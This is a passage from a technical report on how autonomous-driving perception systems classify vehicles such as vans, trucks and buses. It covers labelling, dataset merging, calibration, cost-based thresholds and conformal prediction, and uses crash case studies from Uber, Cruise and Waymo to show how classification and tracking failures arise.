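No row separates the two vans, because annotators see only their identical bodies. In a simulator, developers can set a vehicle's mass, so a definition can use it. ASAM's *Review feedback*, a comment page on a simulation standard, quotes a definition of a truck as a goods vehicle with at least four wheels and a maximum mass above 3.5 tonnes. This definition follows the official categories N2 and N3, while N1 vans share a class with passenger cars. The 3.8-tonne van is therefore a truck, and the 3.5-tonne van isn't. A team that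 trained a camera classifier on simulated images with these labels would give it identical pictures of the two vans with different labels.

### Joining classes for scoring

Annotators often label objects with finer classes than researchers use to score models. The supplement to *nuScenes* reduces the 23 classes to ten for the detection challenge and seven for tracking. Articulated and rigid buses both become "bus", and adults, children, construction workers and police officers all become "pedestrian". Ambulances and police cars drop out of both challenges, so the challenge scores don't measure how well a model recognises them.

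Argoverse's *Motion Forecasting*, which deals with predicting where road users will go, lists ten classes, including "vehicle" and "bus" but no truck. An articulated lorry and a hatchback therefore share a class, even though their differences in braking and turning would seem to matter a good deal for these predictions.

Merging classes can raise a classifier's score without improving the software. Zhang and colleagues first tested their lidar classifier on seven KITTI categories, including car, van and truck, and it classified 92.0% of objects correctly. When they merged those three into one class, accuracy rose to 96.2%. The error rate roughly halved, so about half of the original errors were probably confusions among the three. They justified the merger by saying that the three are equally important to self-driving cars, but that depends on how the rest of the system uses the label. The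 assumption would be reasonable for a planner that keeps the same distance from all three, but Autoware's prediction model, for example, treats trucks and cars as different categories.

### Merging datasets

Developers may want to train one model on several datasets to get more examples or more varied roads. If one dataset's classes subdivide another's, developers can merge the finer classes without relabeling the images. For example, they can merge bendy and rigid buses in one dataset to match "bus" in another. Combining datasets is harder when their classes only partly overlap, as with SemanticKITTI and Argoverse 2.

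Suppose a team wants to combine these two without checking any labels and without contradictions. It has to join any classes that may contain the same kind of vehicle:

1. SemanticKITTI's "car" overlaps with Argoverse's "regular vehicle", so these two join.
2. "Regular vehicle" includes pickups, which SemanticKITTI counts as trucks. SemanticKITTI's "truck" therefore joins too, and brings in Argoverse's trucks, box trucks and truck cabs.
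3. SemanticKITTI's "truck" also includes attached trailers, so Argoverse's trailer class has to join.
4. SemanticKITTI puts other trailers in "other-vehicle", so that class joins as well, along with the buses in it.

Datasets disagree about how to classify pickups and trailers, and these two disagreements are enough to remove every distinction between large and small vehicles. The result is one class for everything from a hatchback to an articulated bus, roughly as in Waymo's bounding-box labels.

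The team could instead match classes by name, such as "truck" with "truck", and accept that some labels would conflict. Pickups would then be trucks in the German recordings and regular vehicles in Argoverse's. The model might learn to tell the datasets apart by their sensors and label pickups according to each dataset's definition. This would work well on both tests but would not help in a car with a third kind of sensor.

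Conversion software makes this kind of merging easy to do and easy to overlook. py123d, a tool that converts driving datasets to a common format, has a function that translates each dataset's labels into a default set. Its *Waymo Open Dataset* page lists the original box labels as vehicle, pedestrian, sign, cyclist and unknown. A translation can merge these classes, but it can't split Waymo's vehicle boxes into cars, vans and buses, because the annotators never recorded that distinction.

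Someone has to go back to the recordings to split a class. Waymo did this for its own data when it added finer lidar labels, with 23 classes across 1,150 recorded segments (Waymo, 2022). These labels distinguish cars, trucks and buses, and have a fallback class called "other vehicle". They lack the trailer class found in Waymo's camera labels. In 2023, Oxford Brookes University released another set of labels for Waymo's data, called ROAD-Waymo. Waymo lists "large-vehicle" among the types of road user in ROAD-Waymo.

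SemanticKITTI and Argoverse 2 could need fairly little relabelling. Annotators would have to separate the pickups and trailers from SemanticKITTI's trucks and sort the contents of "other-vehicle". Most of the car labels could stay, but annotators would need to check them for extended vans and courier vans. The team would also have to write a precise rule for those vans, since Argoverse's definitions don't provide one.

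An engineer who wants a "heavy vehicle" class has to build it from a dataset's existing classes. In Argoverse 2, the obvious choice is to combine the bus and truck classes with LARGE_VEHICLE. This combination includes the articulated bus and leaves out the pickup and, probably, both vans. In SemanticKITTI, the nearest equivalent is "truck" plus "other-vehicle", which includes the pickup, rated at 3.2 tonnes, and an empty caravan, but leaves out the van rated at 3.8 tonnes. A classifier trained on this combination could match every label and still classify the pickup as heavy and the heavier van as light.

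## How does a classifier turn examples into a boundary?

During training, software adjusts a very large set of numbers until the classifier's outputs match the labels on example vehicles. These numbers determine the boundary between "car" and "truck", but the code contains no explicit rule such as "trucks are longer than six metres". Engineers can therefore find the boundary only by testing the classifier on many vehicles and seeing where its output changes.

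### From laser points to scores

The lidar classifier of Zhang and colleagues, which did better once they merged cars, vans and trucks, builds on PointNet, a neural network that works directly on laser points. Each point has three coordinates and a fourth number that marks it as either a real reflection or a filler point in the area hidden from the sensor. The network applies the same arithmetic to every point, then keeps only the largest value of each output across all the points. The result is a fixed-length list of numbers, called features, however many points the object had. Nobody decides in advance what each feature measures. Depending on the training, one might respond to a tall flat back and another to a gap behind the cab.

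The last layer computes one number per class, called a logit:

z_k = w_k · h + b_k

Here *h* is the list of features, *w_k* a list of weights for class *k*, and *b_k* a constant. The dot means that the software multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. A function called softmax then turns the logits into class scores that are positive and add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

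Suppose one of the panel vans gets a logit of 2 for "car", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "bus". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the scores are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The label is "car". It would change to "truck" where the two logits are equal:

(w_truck − w_car) · h + (b_truck − b_car) = 0

This equation is the boundary between the two classes. The features in *h* are complicated functions of thousands of readings, so nobody can convert the equation into metres or tonnes by reading the weights.

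Some detectors skip softmax and compute a separate score for each class. The scores then don't have to add up to 1, so the van could score 0.6 as a car and 0.5 as a truck.

### How labels move the boundary

Training needs a measure of how badly the scores fit the labels. The standard one is cross-entropy:

L = −Σ_k t_k ln p_k

The target *t_k* is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, so the loss is −ln of the score for the labelled class. If an annotator labelled the van above "truck", the loss is −ln 0.245, or 1.41. It would fall to 0.11 if the truck score were 0.9.

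The software then calculates how quickly the loss changes with each logit. With softmax, this rate is *p_k* − *t_k*. For this van, the rate is −0.755 for truck, 0.665 for car and 0.090 for bus, so raising the truck logit and lowering the other two reduces the loss. The software adjusts the weights slightly to move the logits in those directions, then repeats the process many thousands of times with other examples. The same weights are used for all vehicles, so correcting one van's score also shifts the scores of similar vans.

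Labels determine the boundary only where there are examples. Imagine a training set in which every panel van is under 6 metres and labelled "car", every box truck is over 7 metres and labelled "truck", and nothing lies in between. Any cut-off between 6 and 7 metres fits these labels. How the classifier labels a 6.5-metre van will depend on factors such as the network's design, its random starting weights and the order of the examples. Two models could both have perfect test scores and still disagree about that van.

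The mix of examples also affects the boundary. If a dataset contains 100 vans that look alike, 70 labelled "truck" and 30 "car", the best truck score for that appearance is 0.7. If the team then adds 70 more such vans from a depot, all labelled "truck", the best score rises to 140/170, or 0.82, although nobody has changed the definition of a truck. Common classes also tend to dominate the training. Zhang and colleagues' classifier correctly classified 92.0% of all objects in seven classes, but its average accuracy was only 78.4% when every class counted equally.

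### Seven votes out of ten

Annotators often disagree about a van, whether because the instructions are loose or because they have different standards. Suppose ten of them look at the same van and seven choose "truck". A team can keep the votes as a soft label, which gives each class its share of them, here 0.7 for "truck" and 0.3 for "car". If *p* is the model's truck score, the loss becomes

L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

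The slope of the loss is −0.7/*p* + 0.3/(1 − *p*), which is zero when 0.7(1 − *p*) = 0.3*p*, so the loss is lowest at *p* = 0.7. The loss is 0.69 at a score of 0.5, 0.61 at 0.7 and 0.76 at 0.9. An overconfident truck score of 0.99 for this van would give a loss of 1.39, more than twice the minimum.

More often, teams take a majority vote and store the single label "truck". The loss is then −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to "truck", and it keeps falling as *p* approaches 1. A van that seven of ten annotators called a truck now has the same target as an articulated lorry that all ten called a truck, so the model cannot learn from the van's label that the annotators disagreed.

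Majority voting discards disagreement among annotators, but hard labels can preserve it if each comes from a single annotator. If ten identical-looking vans each go to a different annotator and seven are labeled as trucks, the average loss is lowest when the classifier gives "truck" a probability of 0.7, just as it would be if every van had a soft label of 0.7. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) uses this equivalence to compare training on soft labels with training on single labels drawn at random from the same annotators' votes.

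Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared soft labels with majority votes on three datasets, including 1,103 small photographs from ten categories, cars and trucks among them, chosen to cover the whole range from agreement to dispute. Accuracy was practically the same, at 78.1% with soft labels and 78.5% with majority votes. But soft labels brought the scores closer to the annotators' votes, reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them (which is zero only when two distributions are identical) from 0.596 to 0.406. The models' uncertainty also followed human disagreement more closely from picture to picture, with a correlation of 0.49 instead of 0.35. The tests used a small classifier on top of a frozen network, and neither of the other two datasets contained pictures, so the results don't show how much a driving system would gain.

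A large set of soft labels now exists for driving data. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had at least 11 people vote on every object in KITTI's training images and in three other datasets. Some objects had received two boxes, for example because one person had marked a car and another a van, and experts merged these so that all the votes counted towards one object. Eleven votes on a KITTI object took 18.5 seconds in total, or about 325 hours for the 63,348 objects in the new labels. A company could afford that, but it is hard to justify for objects that are easy to classify. Penquitt and colleagues collected further votes only for ambiguous objects, which seems a sensible compromise.

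Ordinary detectors do not reproduce these votes well. If people split 0.7 to 0.3 over a van and a detector gives it 0.95 and 0.05, the two distributions are 0.25 apart, because a quarter of the probability is on the wrong class. On everyday photographs, Penquitt and colleagues found average distances between 0.25 and 0.75 for correctly located objects. Training two detectors on soft labels improved the match only slightly, which the researchers attribute to loss functions designed for single labels.

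Even this project excludes disputed vans from part of its testing. Penquitt and colleagues computed the usual accuracy scores only on objects for which one class received at least 80% of the vote, so they would leave out our van, whose top class received seven votes out of ten.

### What a score of 0.7 can mean

A truck score of 0.7 may have very different causes:

- Everyone sees the van clearly, but three annotators in ten don't use "truck" for vans of that size.
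- The object is a dark shape 200 metres away, and seven in ten such shapes turn out to be trucks.
- The labels come from vehicle papers, and seven in ten vans with this body have a rated mass above the limit.

The first is uncertainty about what the word means, and the other two are uncertainty about the object. A planner that receives only a score of 0.7 cannot determine whether waiting for a better view would reduce the uncertainty.

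Collecting more votes doesn't separate these causes by itself. *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (2024), which predicts annotators' answers by machine, uses a single measure of ambiguity for both objects that are too hard to see in the image and variation that would remain under ideal conditions. A "can't solve" button, which Penquitt and colleagues also gave their annotators, helps a little because people who can't make out the shape can press it instead of guessing. It would be better to ask annotators separately whether they can see the vehicle well enough and what to call it.

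### Deriving the threshold from costs

Taking the class with the highest score treats all mistakes as equally bad. They rarely are. Let *p* be the probability that an object is heavy. If the vehicle treats it as heavy, there is a chance of 1 − *p* that this is a false alarm, with cost C_false. If the vehicle treats it as light, there is a chance of *p* that this is a miss, with cost C_miss. Treating it as heavy is cheaper on average when

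(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

and rearranging gives the decision threshold:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold is 0.5 if both errors carry the same penalty. If a false alarm has a penalty of 1 and a miss has a penalty of 9, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The van in the first example scored 0.245 as a truck and 0.090 as a bus. If both classes count as heavy, its probability of being heavy is 0.335. Its label is "car", but treating it as light has an expected penalty of 3.0, compared with 0.67 for treating it as heavy.

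The consequences of wrongly classifying a vehicle as heavy depend on the manoeuvre. Leaving an extra 20 centimetres beside a van that turns out to be light does almost no harm, so the threshold for that can be very low. Waiting behind a supposed lorry instead of overtaking it delays the car, so the threshold should be higher. If the planner receives the score and not only the label, it can reasonably treat the same van as heavy for one purpose and light for another.

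Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, apply this rule to an earlier decision, whether to keep a detection at all. They write the threshold as 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms the user would accept to avoid one miss, so λ = 9 again gives 0.1. They contrast this with fixing the share of misses in advance. When they fixed it at 20%, false alarms ranged from 1.6 per image in the easiest conditions to 117 in the hardest night-time ones. No threshold could recover the 11–18% of objects for which the detector produced no matching box even at its lowest score setting.

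In setting their costs, Taylor and colleagues also count a truck that the detector calls a car as correctly detected, arguing that such confusions "are not safety misses". That is reasonable if the only question is whether something is in the way. A team that wants its car to leave extra room around heavy vehicles would have to assign these confusions their own cost.

### Are the scores probabilities?

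The derivation assumes that *p* is a real probability, and a softmax score often isn't. Taylor and colleagues looked at detections in fog that scored about 9.1%, the threshold for λ = 10, and found that 17% of them were real objects. The scores were too low, so the rule was discarding objects it should have kept.

Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. To measure this, engineers sort detections into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of detections that are correct:

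D-ECE = Σ_b w_b × |s_b − π_b|

For bin *b*, *s_b* is the average score, *π_b* is the share of detections that are correct, and *w_b* is the bin's share of all detections. Suppose one bin has 600 detections with an average score of 0.9, and 80% are correct. The other has 400 with an average score of 0.3, and 35% are correct. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%.

Engineers can correct the scores after training without changing the rest of the model. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number *T*. In a detector that scores each class separately, *T* = 1.6 would reduce a score of 0.90 to 0.80. Platt scaling also adds a constant. Isotonic regression fits a step function whose only constraint is that it never decreases. All three methods need labelled data that was not used in training.

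*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested these corrections on a camera detector and a lidar detector, using data from nuScenes and recordings artificially corrupted with effects such as snow or excessive brightness. The table gives the calibration error in per cent, averaged over the classes.

| Correction | Camera | Camera, corrupted | Lidar | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
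| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| One temperature for all classes | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| One staircase for all classes | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| A staircase for each class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| The same, adjusted for unfamiliar objects | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Correcting each class separately made by far the largest difference. A single correction mostly fits the most common classes, and the scores for trucks or buses may be wrong in a different way from those for cars. On the corrupted recordings, the error remaining after this correction was about two and a half times as high for the camera and nearly four times as high for the lidar, so a threshold that was right in the calibration data may be wrong in snow. The last row shows Beemelmanns and colleagues' method, which estimates how much an object's features resemble those seen in training and adjusts the score accordingly.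 It helped only a little here, but it reduced the error from 5.1% to 3.6% when they trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore.

A well-calibrated classifier can still be useless, though. One that gave every object in Zhang and colleagues' test a truck score of 0.038 would be perfectly calibrated, because 3.8% of the objects were trucks. Calibration is also measured against the dataset's labels, so if annotators call every panel van a car, a truck score of 0.01 is well calibrated for both vans, whatever their mass.

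### Stand-ins for mass

A team that cares about mass has to use proxies, and each visible one has its own weaknesses.

Length is probably the most useful feature, because long vehicles are usually heavy and lidar can measure length well from the side. But when a car is directly behind a van, its sensors detect mainly the van's back doors, and the software has to estimate the length from the shape of the rear. A pickup with a trailer can also be longer than a small lorry.

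Height helps a classifier identify box trucks and double-decker buses as heavy vehicles, but it is misleading for a high-roof van full of parcels, which may weigh less than a low flatbed carrying steel. Yao and colleagues point out that conventional automotive radar does not measure height, although newer models with vertically stacked antennas do.

The number of axles is closely related to how much a vehicle is built to carry. Three or more on a single vehicle are strong evidence that it is heavy, but two are weak evidence either way, since hatchbacks, vans, small lorries and most city buses all have two. Axles can also be hard to count because the wheels are low down and other traffic easily hides them.

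Body type separates vans from box trucks fairly well, because both annotators and cameras can detect whether the cargo compartment is separate from the cab, but it cannot distinguish two vans with the same body. The strength of a radar echo cannot identify an object by itself, according to Yao and colleagues, because too many other factors affect it. Large metal objects reflect strongly, but so do manhole covers.

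Combining proxies doesn't help distinguish the two vans, because the vans match on every proxy. A classifier can at best learn what share of vans with this appearance have a rated mass above the limit. Say the limit is 3.5 tonnes and the share is 30%. Both vans should then get a score of 0.3. If treating a heavy van as light is nine times as bad as treating a light van as heavy, the vehicle should treat both as heavy. It will be wrong about the 3.5-tonne van, but this policy does less harm on average than treating such vans as light. If only 5% of such vans exceeded the limit, the vehicle should treat both as light.

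So a proxy can support a sensible decision even where it cannot identify the class. However, ordinary image labels do not contain the share, so it has to come from another source, such as registration data for the area where the vehicle drives.

### Severity in the classes or in the training

Cross-entropy loss depends only on the score a model gives the correct class. If an articulated lorry gets a truck score of 0.1, the loss is 2.30 whether the other 0.9 goes to "bus" or to "pedestrian". *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (Mori, Brown and Peters, 2023) criticises the standard loss for neglecting the relations between classes and the severity of confusing them.

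One remedy is to arrange the classes in a hierarchy, for example with "truck" and "bus" under "heavy vehicle", and "heavy vehicle" and "car" under "vehicle". If an object scores 0.48 as a car, 0.45 as a truck, 0.05 as a bus and 0.02 as a pedestrian, adding the scores gives a probability of 0.98 that it is a vehicle and 0.50 that it is a heavy one. The software can then respond to the object as a vehicle while its weight class is still uncertain. Vans are still hard to place, because each class in a tree has only one parent, so "van" has to go under either the light vehicles or the heavy ones.

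Training can also use the hierarchy, by making the loss larger when the model's answer is further from the label in the tree. Mori and colleagues say that such a loss is hard to optimise, and that it penalises a mistake and its reverse equally even though one may be more dangerous. Their example is that mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than the reverse. Likewise, a vehicle that mistakes a lorry for a car could leave too little room, while the reverse mistake usually leaves more than necessary.

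A simpler way to include severity is to give the examples different weights. Suppose a team multiplies the loss by 9 for every object labelled "heavy", and 10% of the vans with a certain appearance have that label. The average loss is

L(p) = −9 × 0.1 ln p − 0.9 ln(1 − p)

and it is lowest at *p* = 0.5. With the weights, a threshold of 0.5 therefore puts the boundary exactly where an unweighted model with a threshold of 0.1 would put it. But the weighted score is no longer a probability, because it shows 0.5 for something that is true 10% of the time. And if the team later decides that a miss costs 20 instead of 9, it has to train the model again or work out a correction.

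Changing the threshold therefore seems better than weighting the loss, at least for a model that fits the data well. Taylor and colleagues' results support this. They trained separate models with different weights for misses and compared them with a single model whose threshold they moved. The costs differed by at most 0.3%.

### Sets of classes with a guarantee

A classifier doesn't have to choose one class. It can return a set, such as {car, truck}, with a guarantee that the labelled class is in the set for, say, 90% of objects. The technique is called conformal prediction. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, apply it to driving data. In a basic version it works like this:

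1. Take some labelled objects that the model did not see in training, for example 999.
2. For each one, add up the class scores from the highest down to and including the score of the labelled class.
3. Sort the 999 totals and take the 900th smallest as the cut-off. (In general, for *n* objects and an error rate α, it is the total at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.)
4. For a new object, add classes in order of score until their total reaches the cut-off.

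If the cut-off is 0.85, the van with scores of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 gets the set {car, truck}, because the score for "car" alone is below the cut-off and the scores for "car" and "truck" add up to 0.91. A planner could then use the more cautious of its behaviours for cars and trucks.

The guarantee holds even if the scores are uncalibrated, but the new objects and the 999 old ones must be exchangeable, which means roughly that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. They are not exchangeable if, for example, the new objects are seen in a snowstorm and the old ones were not.

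The 90% guarantee also holds only on average over all objects. Only 3.8% of the objects in Zhang and colleagues' test were trucks, so a method could leave "truck" out of the set for every truck and still be right for 90% of objects. A team that cares about heavy vehicles should therefore calibrate trucks separately, which requires enough labelled trucks.

The sets can also become too large to use. Taylor and colleagues reproduced an earlier conformal method on a detector with 80 everyday classes. Depending on the settings, the average set contained between 0.75 and 67 classes, while error rates stayed near 5%. An average below 1 means that some sets were empty. They also describe a method for driving scenes that replaces a large set with the common parent of its classes, which reduced the average size from 6.16 to 1.00. A planner can handle one class more easily than six, but if "vehicle"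 replaces "car" and "truck", the planner loses information about size.

### Predicting size instead of a class

For many purposes, a planner needs a vehicle's dimensions more than its category. Detectors already estimate length, width and height, and can also estimate the uncertainty of each measurement. If a detector estimates a van's length as 5.9 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and the errors are normally distributed, the chance that the van is longer than 6 metres is about 31%. When the plan varies smoothly with length, a small error in the length changes the plan only slightly.

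The uncertainty needs calibration too, so that a 90% interval contains the true length nine times out of ten. Beemelmanns and colleagues measured the average gap between stated and actual coverage across confidence levels. For the dimensions of vehicles and other objects, the gap was 4.6 percentage points with their camera detector and fell to 2.1 points when they corrected the uncertainty separately for each class. On corrupted recordings, it was 4.2 points after the same correction.

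Conformal prediction can also provide intervals with guaranteed coverage here. Ries and colleagues applied it to the edges of boxes in camera images, allowing each of the four edges an error rate of 2.5% to get a rate of 10% for the whole box. They then compared fixed-width intervals with intervals that widen when the detector is less certain. The adaptive intervals matched the labelled boxes better, with up to 19% more overlap, and still achieved the required coverage. Both kinds of interval give positions in the image, so the software must combine them with distance to convert them to metres.

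Size is a good substitute for "heavy vehicle" when judging whether there is room to merge in front of something or how far its rear will swing out. It works less well for braking distance, which depends on load and brakes. Any rule that begins at a certain length, such as not overtaking vehicles over 12 metres on a narrow road, brings back a boundary, but now an engineer can read and change it.

### Classes in words

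An open-vocabulary detector has no fixed list of classes. The user types a description, and the software converts the text and each part of the image into lists of numbers, then scores each part by how well its list matches the text's. Changing "truck" to "heavy goods vehicle" changes the boundary without new training. The model applies a meaning it learned from captions and labels that many people wrote for other purposes, rather than the word's ordinary meaning directly. That learned meaning is no easier to inspect than the boundary of an ordinary classifier.

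Penquitt and colleagues compared three open-vocabulary detectors with conventional ones using average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding many objects with few false alarms. On KITTI's original labels, the open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO scored 29.2, while RT-DETR, a conventional detector trained on KITTI, scored 78.5. On the new labels, Grounding DINO rose to 39.4 and RT-DETR fell to 27.3. The other two open-vocabulary detectors scored 24.4 and 9.6 on the new labels. Most of the change came from small or distant objects that the original annotators had left out, rather than from disputes over vans. Still, the change shows how closely a conventional detector reproduces the habits of the people who labelled its training data, including which objects they ignored.

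General models that accept both images and text can follow longer instructions. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving scenes, used one of these models with a long prompt to sort vehicles automatically. The prompt puts minivans and pickups under "Car", box trucks and delivery trucks under "Truck", dump trucks and cement mixers under "Construction vehicle", and trailers under "Other". The rule about pickups appears three times. The model must also give a confidence between 0 and 1 and a short reason. It writes this confidence as part of its answer, so engineers would have to check its calibration as they would for any other score.

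Of these methods, a prompt is the closest to a written boundary, since anyone can read it and object to it. It has the same gaps as other labelling instructions. The prompt in *AnchorReasoning* doesn't mention panel vans, so the model has to group them with either minivans or delivery trucks.

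## What happens when an object fits no class well?

A panel van may be hard to tell from a truck, but the software predicts motion along a lane for both classes. The consequences are worse when an object, such as a person pushing a bicycle, resembles several classes that move differently. The classifier may then change the object's label several times within a few seconds, and the outcome depends heavily on how the rest of the software responds to each change.

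### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown.

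The software used an object's class to predict what it would do. It usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it treated the object as static and ignored it unless the object was directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

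The first three columns of the table condense the NTSB's timeline. The last column is a rough estimate of the constant braking rate the car would have needed to stop in time. A car at speed *v* that brakes at rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, and with *t* seconds left it has *vt*, so *a* = *v*/(2*t*). The estimate ignores the short delay before brakes take effect.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Braking needed (m/s²) |
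|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 2 |
| 5.2 | Other | Static | 2 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.5 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | 4 |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 4 |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path | 6.5 |
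| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | 8 |

Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, but until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software did not predict that she would enter the car's path. Just after most changes of class, it had no history for her and predicted that she would stay where she was. When a class lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software used both that history and the goal assigned to the class to predict that she would travel along the lane like a car or a cyclist.

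A person walking at an ordinary pace moves about 1.4 metres in a second, so two positions measured a second apart would have shown that the object was moving sideways towards the car's lane, whatever its class. Classifying it correctly would also have helped, but only to a limited extent, because the software never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the pedestrian's observed speed, while it continued to classify them as a pedestrian.

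By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the crash required harder braking than the software's limit of 7 m/s². In such emergencies, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the human operator had a chance to take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, braking within the limit still could not prevent a collision, so the software sounded an alert and began only a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

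The NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, not the misclassification. Her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a video and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing causes, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. It also lists Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

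The classification problem appears in a separate finding, that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from limitations it should have anticipated. This placement seems right, because any classifier will sometimes misclassify a person with a bicycle at night, and Uber had removed one of the protections against such errors by switching off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with that system on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

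Uber then changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes and to use them in predicting its path. It also added crossing outside a crosswalk to the possible goals for pedestrians, and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. But the new version also classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of keeping earlier positions.

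### An articulated bus and a towed pickup

Later cases involve vehicles much more similar to the test vehicles in this report's comparison of classes. Most of what is known about these cases comes from recall reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. In these reports, a recall usually means a software update, and the company itself describes the fault.

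In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. As Cruise explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car at first detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus slowed. The software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow, so the car braked too late.

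The error came from the motion model's assumption about how the bus's two linked sections move together, so a better label would not have fixed it. Cruise's software correctly represented the bus as two linked sections, but this made its prediction worse. A cruder system that tracked only the back of the bus, as a box of unknown type, would have had direct evidence that the box was slowing down.

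In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix, several minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and it stuck out into the next lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup did not follow behind the tow truck as a towed vehicle normally would. Nobody was hurt. Waymo began updating its cars that month and later filed the recall to inform the public.

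This was another fault in the motion model, though an unusual shape triggered it. Waymo did not mention a classification error. It would have been correct to label the vehicle a "pickup" and to record a link between the two vehicles, as annotators do in CATS-V2V. Neither would have helped if the software always predicted that linked vehicles would travel in line.

### Waymo and school buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced this to a conflict between stopping for school buses and keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. After an update changed how the software predicted others' intentions, it could treat a waiting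 car as blocking the bus and make it move.

The cars recognised the buses well enough to stop for them, but two rules applied to the same vehicle and the wrong one took priority. The fault was therefore in behaviour, and a change in prediction had exposed it. Waymo installed a correction in November 2025 and recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

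The immediate cause of an incident in Austin in January 2026 was a recognition error by a human. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The question was also badly designed, since "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were not active.

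In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after the correction. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

### Keeping the track when the class changes

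The most direct fix for the Tempe problem is to store an object's movement separately from its class. A tracker can estimate position and velocity from successive measurements and update the probability of each class in parallel. A change in the most likely class then does not alter the velocity estimate.

The class estimate can also build on earlier readings. Suppose a detector chooses among vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle, and reports the right class 60% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. It reports "bicycle", "vehicle" and "bicycle" for one object. If all three classes were equally likely at the start, the relative weights are

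- bicycle: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.072
- vehicle: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.024
- pedestrian: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

Dividing each value by the sum of all three gives probabilities of 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08, so one stray reading no longer changes the label. The calculation assumes that errors in successive readings are independent, which they often aren't. A person pushing a bicycle looks like a cyclist in many consecutive frames, and multiplying in the same error each time raises the probability of the wrong label.

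Keeping an object's history can also go wrong when the tracker links two different objects. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and the tracker mistakes her for part of the van, it assigns her the van's speed of zero. Some matching rules are therefore necessary, but they must be loose enough for a track to survive a change of class. If the rules depend on class, as Autoware's do, a new label could still break a track.

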